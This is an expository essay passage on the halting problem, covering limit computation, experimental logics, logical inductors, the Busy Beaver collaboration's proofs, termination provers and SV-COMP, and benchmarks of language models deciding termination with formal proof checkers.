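Trial and error fails for the question of whether a program halts on *every* input. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is true exactly when a program that searches for a twin prime pair beyond N halts for every N. A reasoner could answer "yes" each time the search finds a new pair and "no" while waiting for the next. The answer settles on "no" if there are only finitely many pairs, but keeps switching forever if there are infinitely many.

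No cleverer method works for all programs. Let M be any method that gives an answer, "yes" or "no", at each stage 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider this program:

```
contrary(n):
    for t = n, n + 1, n + 2, ...:
        if M's answer about contrary at stage t is "no": halt
```

If M settles on "yes", then after some stage it never answers "no". For any n beyond that stage, `contrary` runs forever, so "yes" is wrong. If M settles on "no", `contrary` finds a "no" whatever n it starts from, so it halts on every input and "no" is wrong. M must therefore settle on the wrong answer or never settle.

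Putnam also showed that trial and error can settle exactly the questions that a machine with a halting oracle can decide. To settle such a question by trial and error, we run the oracle machine repeatedly, using the current answers of `guess` in place of the oracle's. The machine makes only finitely many queries before it stops, so the answers it uses eventually become correct, and so does its result. Conversely, a machine with a halting oracle can determine whether a trial-and-error program will change its answer after stage t, because a search for a later change halts only if there is one. The machine tries t = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a stage after which the answer never changes.

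### Theories that withdraw their theorems

Mathematicians also reject things they once accepted, such as Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså, 2017) investigates what "provable in the long run" could mean when people delete axioms, add new ones or change their rules of reasoning.

Robert Jeroslow's "experimental logics", introduced in 1975, model reasoners that revise their answers. Godziszewski describes them in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*. At each time, a program determines which texts the logic accepts as justifications of which sentences. A sentence is *recurring* if, however long we wait, the logic will again accept some justification of it, perhaps a different one each time. It is *stable* if, from some time on, the logic always accepts one particular justification of it. The recurring sentences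 are the theorems, and the logic is *convergent* if they are all stable. The theorem sets of convergent logics are exactly the sets of sentences that trial and error can settle.

Jeroslow proved that incompleteness returns:

If a convergent experimental logic is consistent, includes PA and is closed under deduction, then some program never halts, but the statement that it never halts is not a theorem of the logic.

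To prove this, suppose that such a logic has every true sentence of the form "P never halts". As in Gödel's proof, there is a sentence A that PA proves equivalent to "from some time on, the logic never accepts a justification of A". There are two cases:

1. Suppose the logic gives up A for good at some time. A search for a later acceptance then never halts. By assumption the logic has this fact as a theorem, and A follows from it. So A is a theorem after all, which is a contradiction.
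2. Suppose A is a theorem. Since the logic is convergent, it accepts one justification of A at every time from some point on. A search for a later time at which it rejects that justification never halts. The logic has this fact as a theorem too, and it implies that the logic never gives up A, which is equivalent to ¬A. The logic therefore proves both A and ¬A, so it is inconsistent.

`guess` can still settle on the truth about every program that never halts, because it answers only halting questions. Jeroslow's logic must also contain everything that follows from its theorems. For example, if P runs forever on input 7, it follows that P runs forever on *some* input. If a logic contained every true sentence of the first kind and no false sentence of the second, trial and error could settle whether a program halts on every input, which is impossible.

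A convergent logic can still answer every question. *Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) restates a classical theorem that trial and error can produce a consistent extension of PA that proves or refutes every sentence. One method is to go through the sentences in order and accept each one, replacing it with its negation if a search finds a contradiction with PA and the earlier choices. Each choice settles once the earlier ones have. By Jeroslow's theorem, the resulting theory lacks ¬H(P) for some program P that never halts. Since the theory answers every question, it contains the false sentence H(P). The procedure never corrects this mistake because H(P) does not contradict PA or the earlier choices.

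Godziszewski identifies what people can know in mathematics with what trial and error can settle, which seems too broad. Given a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, `guess` immediately answers "does not halt". If the conjecture is true, that answer is correct and `guess` will never revise it, but nobody would say that running `guess` had given us knowledge that the conjecture is true.

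### Prices instead of answers

The answer "does not halt" on its own also doesn't indicate how likely it is to change. A probability would, but ordinary probability theory doesn't help with mathematical questions, because it requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of everything that follows logically, including the value of the 87,653rd digit of π.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. They modelled the reasoner as a market in which, each day, a program sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents acts as a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow proof search releases theorems. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of PA with a proof of at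 most n characters.

A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices so far, in amounts that vary continuously with those prices. A trader is *efficient* if some program can write out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n³. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial.

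Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its losses stay within some fixed limit across all days and all these assignments, while its possible gains have no limit. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits them.

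For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a little money until the proof appears and then gains 50 cents every day, so these prices fail the criterion.

### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor. The program first combines all efficient traders into one. It lists the traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and stopping each program when its time runs out. For trader k and each budget of b dollars, it scales down the trades so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars. It then multiplies the resulting trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds them all together.

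The combined trader can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, so does one of its budgeted versions. The combined trader then exploits the market too, since a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

The program then looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Any list of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit.

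An exact solution might involve irrational prices, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n under any assignment. The gains over all days add up to less than $1, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

### Halting questions in the market

Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be programs with inputs, and suppose that an efficient program can write out their texts. The programs themselves may take any amount of time to run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the following about any logical inductor that uses PA:

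- If all the programs halt, the price of "Pₙ halts" on day n tends to $1.
- If PA proves of each program that it never halts, the price of "Pₙ halts" on day n tends to $0.
- If none of the programs halts, whether or not PA can prove it, the price of "Pₙ halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to $0 for every computable function f.

The first theorem would be trivial on its own, since a market could price every such sentence at $1. The difficulty is to satisfy all three at once. The idea of the proof is that if the price of "Pₙ halts" were below 90 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy one share, wait for a proof that Pₙ halts, collect at least 10 cents of profit and repeat. The trader's gains would have no limit, even though it would never have more than a dollar at stake. The market therefore has to raise the price by day n, even if Pₙ takes far longer than n days to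 finish. The third theorem holds for a similar reason. A proof in PA can refute each sentence by tracing the program for f(n) steps, so a trader could profit by selling.

Some programs follow no useful pattern. Suppose Pₙ computes a very distant digit of π, halts if it is a 7 and loops otherwise. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the price of "Pₙ halts" on day n tends to 10 cents as n grows. Once the proof search later finds the digit for a particular Pₙ, the price of that sentence moves towards $0 or $1.

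The search for a contradiction in PA runs forever, but PA can't prove that it does. By the third theorem, the market's probability that the search will halt within f(n) steps tends to 0, however fast f grows. But the price of "the search halts" does not tend to $0. If it did, a trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. Since PA never refutes the sentence, some assignment would always make each of these shares worth $1.

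`guess` does better on this question, because it answers "does not halt" from the start and never changes its answer. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a similar condition, that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as one sees all its instances. "This program never halts" is a general claim, with one instance for each step. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose probabilities for all sentences become logically consistent in the limit can satisfy Gaifman's condition for every general claim. A logical inductor's prices do become consistent in the limit, so some general truths never get a price close to $1.

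### A sentence about its own price

Prices also offer a way to deal with self-reference. For each day n, let Xₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the price of Xₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price on day n is 70 cents, Xₙ is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, Xₙ is false, and anyone who sells a share gains 90 cents. A trader could exploit the market if prices like these kept recurring, so the price of Xₙ on day n tends to 80 cents. The same argument works with any other fraction of a dollar in place of 80 cents.

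A trader that buys at every price below 80 cents and sells at every other price has no price at which it does nothing, so the continuity rule excludes it. Any permitted trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 does neither at some price in between.

Each Xₙ is still either true or false. It is true if its price on day n is 79.9999 cents and false if the price is exactly 80. Anyone can find out which by computing that price, and on later days the market price moves to $1 if Xₙ is true or $0 if it is false. On day n itself, the price is so close to 80 cents that efficient traders cannot profit from the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the share of true sentences among X₁ to Xₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again as n grows. Their result concerns average accuracy over a sequence, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan's limit on calibrated systems applies to systems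 that must be nearly right about each program.

The market can also rely on its own later prices to some extent, whereas Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from proving "if this sentence is provable, it is true" unless it can prove the sentence itself. Given that a sentence's price will later be above 95 cents, the market's probability for that sentence tends to be at least about 95%. The condition has to allow a little leeway around the exact price because of sentences like Xₙ. Xₙ is certainly false if its price on day n is *exactly* 80 cents, but given only that the price will be very close to 80 cents, its probability is about 80%.

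### Computing time and deadlines

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To set one day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each against every assignment of truth values to the sentences traded that day. For 100 sentences, that means checking 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) assignments per list.

The theorems concern what prices tend to, with no limit on how long that takes, so they also guarantee nothing about any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to $0 on day 23, or on each of the first trillion days, it is still a logical inductor.

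*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) objects to all probabilities that one can compute only in the limit, including the final prices of a logical inductor. At any finite step, we don't know how close our approximation is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. The paper concludes that such probabilities are, for its purposes, as useless as ones that arithmetic cannot define.

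A faster algorithm would not remove this problem. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence, a day after which its price stays within 25 cents of the limit. We could then write this program:

```
R:
    find that day for the sentence "R prints 1"
    compute the sentence's price on that day
    if the price is above 50 cents: print 0
    otherwise: print 1
```

If R prints 0, PA refutes the sentence, so its price tends to $0, but the price was above 50 cents on a day when it should have been within 25 cents of $0. If R prints 1, PA proves the sentence, so its price tends to $1, but the price was at most 50 cents on that day. Either way, the computed deadline is wrong, so no program can compute such deadlines. The argument applies to any computable prices that tend to $1 for theorems of PA and to $0 for sentences PA refutes.

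Many statistical methods also reach the truth only in the limit, but *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* argues that limit-computable probabilities come with no comparable guarantee about how fast the errors shrink. For example, a pollster who wants a margin of error of three percentage points can calculate in advance that a random sample of about 1,100 people will usually be enough. Programs like R make such a calculation impossible for the final prices of a logical inductor.

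## What people and machines have proved about programs they can read

Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. For any finite collection of programs, however, a table of the right answers exists, and a decider could look them up. The hard part is finding the table and proving that every entry is right. In 2024 an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, finished doing this for every Turing machine with five states and two symbols.

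### The five-state machines

Such a machine has a table of ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol, and starts on a tape of zeros. It halts if it reaches a blank entry in the table. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps, S(n), that an n-state machine can take before halting. No program computes S(n) for every n, because running each n-state machine for S(n) steps would settle whether it halts.

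The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum for five states. The bbchallenge Collaboration, an online group, has since proved that it is, as Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

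There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table, but many of them differ only in the names of the states or in instructions that the machine never reaches. The proof therefore starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a blank. It then tries every useful way of filling in that blank and repeats the process with each new machine. If a machine never reaches another blank, its remaining blanks don't matter. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

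The machines that halt are easy, because a computer can run them to the end. For the others, the group wrote deciders, each of which recognises some kinds of machine that run forever. The simplest deciders look for loops. Most of the rest look for a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration, that the machine can't leave, and that contains no halting configuration. A machine with such a set never halts.

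For example, suppose that a machine in state A, on reading 0, writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. Consider the set of all configurations in which the machine is in state A and the cells under its head and to the right all contain 0, whatever is on the left. The machine starts in this set and can never leave it, so it runs forever. The set includes many configurations that the machine never reaches, but the proof still holds, and ignoring the left side makes it shorter.

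The most successful decider records only the short strings of symbols that can occur near the head, and allows any tape that can be built from them. Blanchard and colleagues report that this technique settled slightly more than 99.87% of the machines that were not simple loops. Other deciders treat a long repetition as "this block, any number of times", or describe the set with a finite automaton, a device whose only memory is its current state.

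All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop. At a billion steps a second, a computer would take more than 10³⁵ years to reach that loop. Another, Skelet #17, carries out a disguised version of a Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. The formal proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

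The machines are named after the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, who published a program in 2003 that left only 43 five-state machines unsettled. The program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, so other people couldn't easily check its answers. In Panigrahy and Sharan's terms, it might have been accurate, but few people had grounds to trust it.

The final proof avoids this problem. An anonymous contributor called mxdys released it in the spring of 2024. It is written for the proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq. Coq checks a general proof that each decider's answers are always right, then generates the machines and runs the deciders itself. The whole computation takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121 lines that define the terms and state the theorem. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo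 Fornet used Claude to translate the proof into Lean in July 2026. The translation at first left out two machines, whose proofs followed by 25 July.

Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem requires an agent to be able to prove, for every program, whether a decider errs on it. The general proofs about the deciders provide this sort of knowledge. His critics could fairly doubt that anyone could do this for an arbitrary decider, but people have done it, with skill and patience, for deciders they designed to be provably right.

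A shortage of ideas and labour had kept people from deciding which five-state machines halt. Nobody could be sure beforehand that this was the only obstacle, because one of the machines might have encoded a statement that the usual axioms cannot settle. We now know that a five-state machine that halts from a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps, so a short program can decide every case by running the machine for that many steps and answering "does not halt" if it has not stopped.

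### Antihydra

With six states, the same method of filling in blanks produces about 33 billion machines. In May 2023 BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,458,704 of them as unsettled. The number was 999 by the end of August 2026 and 608 on 30 October. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the October figure both as 608 and as 1,303, the larger count including machines whose answers follow from those of others on the list. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September attributes much of the recent progress to AI systems.

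For many of the machines, running them longer would not settle whether they halt. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of eleven million tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). People can show that such a machine halts only by reading its table and proving rules that compress huge numbers of steps into one.

Some of the remaining machines encode hard questions about numbers. One of them, Antihydra, came to light in June 2024. It has eleven instructions and a blank, and it halts if and only if this program does:

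```
h = 8
c = 0
while c is not -1:
    if h is even: c = c + 2
    if h is odd: c = c - 1
    h = h + (half of h, rounded down)
```

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90. The counter c goes up by 2 for each even value and down by 1 for each odd one, so the program halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

If the values of h were even or odd at random, like coin tosses, c would tend to rise, because it would go down by 1 half the time and up by 2 the other half. Let P(n) be the chance that c ever falls from n to −1. Then P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2), and the solution is P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)ⁿ⁺¹, or about 0.618ⁿ⁺¹. Since c starts at 0, the chance of halting is 62% at the start. But BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports that people have computed 2³⁸ rounds, after which c is above 2³⁷. From there the chance of halting would be less than 1 in 10 to the power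 of 28 billion.

Hardly anyone therefore expects Antihydra to halt, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. The values of h are not random, and a proof would have to show that odd values never become common enough to make it halt. Apart from a shift of 1, these values are K × (3/2)ⁿ rounded down, for a certain constant K. BusyBeaverWiki compares the question to Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing open question about the fractional parts of such numbers before rounding. In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Brubaker points out that Antihydra is similar to the Collatz conjecture but doesn't strictly encode it, though people have said it does. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1 always leads to 1.

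Estimates like the one for Antihydra can also be badly wrong. Blanchard and colleagues mention that a poor probabilistic model can imply that a machine is certain to halt when it provably never does. Another six-state machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting, which wouldn't settle whether it halts even if everyone accepted the model.

As far as anyone knows, proving whether Antihydra halts will require a new idea in number theory, but people do sometimes find such ideas. On 23 September 2026, Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Two months later, Alpöge proved the hypothesis, which established that the machine runs forever.

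### A machine that set theory cannot settle

For other machines, no new idea within the usual axioms would settle whether they halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a machine with 215 states that searches all the proofs in the set theory ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. If ZF also proves only true statements about arithmetic, it does not prove that the machine halts either. ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice to ZF, proves the same statements about halting.

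Gödel's theorem implies that such machines exist, but fitting one into a small table takes ingenuity. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit one in 2016, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reduced the number to 432. The record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215, the last by Vladimir Reshetnikov. ChatGPT helped find two of these machines, and people used Claude to write formal proofs about the last three. The 215-state machine has room for 430 instructions, so its whole table would fit on a page or two.

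ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(215). If ZF could prove that the value was some number k, it could also prove that the machine never halts, because a simulation would show the machine still running after k steps. ZF can prove the value of S(5), so the first value it cannot prove is somewhere from S(6) to S(215). Aaronson once conjectured that it comes no later than S(20). After mxdys found the six-state machine with the enormous run, Aaronson replied to a reader in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that his own guess ought to be lower.

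This is a logical obstacle, but adding the consistency of ZF as an axiom removes it. Antihydra is harder in practice, because nobody knows of a plausible axiom that would settle it.

It is also possible that ZF cannot settle whether Antihydra halts. If so, Antihydra never halts, because ZF can prove that any halting machine halts by tracing its run step by step. A proof that ZF cannot settle the question would therefore also prove that Antihydra never halts.

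### Testing and proving ordinary code

Programmers mostly test their programs on examples instead of proving anything about them. In *Software Intensive Science* (2014), John Symons and Jack Horner argued that testing cannot characterise the errors of large software because there are too many paths through it. If one line in ten is a branch with two outcomes, a 1,000-line program has up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

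Engineers in other fields can also test only a few cases, but they can often infer the rest. A bridge that holds 12 tonnes will hold 11, but a program that gives correct outputs for the inputs 10 and 12 may still have a faulty branch for 11.

Testing can still put an upper limit on how often a program fails. If we draw 3,000 inputs at random from those the program will meet in use and it handles them all correctly, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. The calculation does not depend on the number of paths. But it doesn't tell us which inputs cause failures, and it no longer applies if the program meets different inputs, for example because an attacker chooses them. So Symons and Horner are right about finding and mapping a program's errors, but not about everything useful we can learn about how many there are. The obstacle to complete testing is the time and computing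 it would take, and a general proof can avoid this by covering all the paths at once.

Tests cannot show that a run will last forever, so termination provers work from the text of the program. Here is a small example, with whole numbers x and y:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    ask the user for "a" or "b"
    if "a": subtract 1 from x, and let the user choose any y
    if "b": subtract 1 from y
```

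This loop always ends, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every run, because the user may choose a y as large as she likes. Between any two moments in a run, x falls if the user chose "a" at least once, and otherwise y falls. If a run lasted forever, Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns in infinite collections, would let us pick out infinitely many moments such that the same variable falls from each one to the next. This is impossible because a positive whole number cannot keep falling forever.

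Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko built a prover called Terminator on this principle and described it in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (2006). Charlesworth mentions this Microsoft tool as a practical example. Terminator collects quantities, like x and y above, and searches for a stretch of a run during which none of them falls. If it finds one, it tries to derive a new quantity from it and searches again. If it can show that no such stretch exists, it has proved that the program terminates. Cook and colleagues tested Terminator on Windows device drivers and reported that it could handle pieces of code longer than 20,000 lines. It can fail to find a suitable quantity, or keep adding new ones forever.

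Software verifiers compete every year in SV-COMP. A verifier gets 2 points for correctly answering that a program terminates on all inputs and 1 for correctly answering that it doesn't, provided that it backs up the second answer with an infinite path that another tool can check. It gets 0 for answering "unknown", loses 32 points for wrongly answering that a program terminates, and loses 16 for wrongly answering that it doesn't. To maximise its expected score, a verifier should therefore give either definite answer only if that answer is more than 94% likely to be correct.

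The termination category of SV-COMP 2026 had 2,146 C programs and a maximum score of 3,734. A separate category had 215 programs that used code from Linux device drivers, with a maximum score of 257.

| Tool | Main termination category | Linux drivers |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 37 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 201 |
| AProVE | 2,077 | did not take part |

PROTON won the main category by a wide margin but did poorly on the drivers, so a high score on one collection of programs is weak evidence about another. PROTON also does not prove all its answers. If it finds no infinite path, it falls back on checks that show only that termination is very likely. It is therefore fallible, and it does well because its unproved answers are usually right. Graves-CPA finished the main category with −994 points, which shows how heavily the scoring can penalize mistakes.

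The organisers know the right answer for every program in the contest, so when a tool fails, this is unlikely to be because the answer can't be proved. The tool usually lacks the right method or runs out of time or memory. In the 2025 contest, each run had 15 minutes of processor time. The halting theorem guarantees that no tool can give the right answer for every possible program, but it has little to do with these failures.

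### Language models as deciders

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the 2,328 termination problems from the 2025 contest. About two thirds of the programs terminate. For each program, a model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". It had to support "does not terminate" with an infinite path in the contest's format, but it did not have to support "terminates".

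The researchers collected 20 answers from each model to each problem. In one version of the test, they drew ten of these at random and recorded a verdict only if all the draws that gave one agreed, and "unknown" otherwise. Under this rule GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the 2025 contest, behind PROTON. The smaller model Qwen3-32B scored 2,895 with the rule and 225 without it, because one wrong "terminates" cancels the points from 16 right ones. Asking repeatedly and abstaining after any disagreement makes an unreliable model much safer, but it cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time.

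The models answered correctly much more often than they proved their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program does not terminate, the infinite path it gave as proof passed the check only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, it was right without giving a valid proof, like Fermat in Charlesworth's contrast with Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

Part of this gap comes from the format, which requires a graph of program states. Sultan and colleagues also asked for a simpler answer, the exact condition under which a program runs forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". On 40 short programs, Claude's first attempt was right 87% of the time, compared with 80% in the contest's format on the same programs. On 40 others, whose conditions involve products or squares, it was right 77% of the time. Many of its errors were conditions that guaranteed an infinite run but left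 out some cases.

All the models scored worse on longer programs, and most of GPT-5's errors were on multithreaded programs. Renaming functions and variables made no difference, so memorised answers are probably not the main explanation for the good scores.

An earlier test gave similar results, on programs that Sultan and colleagues describe as less challenging. For *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model of that name, researchers translated C programs into Python and asked models either to answer that a program terminates or to give an input on which it runs forever. With time to reason, both CWM and Qwen3 were right on about 94% of first attempts.

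These experiments used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. They also leave out a model's ability to try again after a checker rejects its proof, which matters a great deal in practice.

### Unreliable authors with reliable checkers

In September 2026, 60 Turing machines with two states and five symbols remained unsettled. On 25 and 26 September, a contributor called prurq reported solving 21 of them with GPT-6 and an AI prover called Aristotle. By 9 October, 22 of the machines had proofs in Lean, and another had turned out to halt. On 3 November, mxdys confirmed the 22 proofs in Rocq, which left 37 machines unsettled.

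Nobody had to decide how far to trust GPT-6, because a model can offer any number of faulty proofs and they only waste time as long as the checker rejects them. Charlesworth distinguishes an agent from its formal system, and here the two are separate pieces of software, the model and the checker. People's conclusions depend only on the checker and on whether they have read the theorem correctly.

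On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October over a sign error. According to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean in mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer could check. Mathematicians have to find any mistakes in the other 400 or so by reading them.

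A checker would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But it could still accept a correct proof of a statement that contained the wrong sign, as six checkers did with Karazoupis's imitation of Goldbach's conjecture.

Being allowed to make mistakes helps a model search for proofs, but it does not expand the set of statements the checker can accept. If the checker uses ZF, every statement it accepts is a theorem of ZF, however the model found the proof. If ZF is consistent, this checker will therefore never accept a proof that the 215-state machine runs forever.
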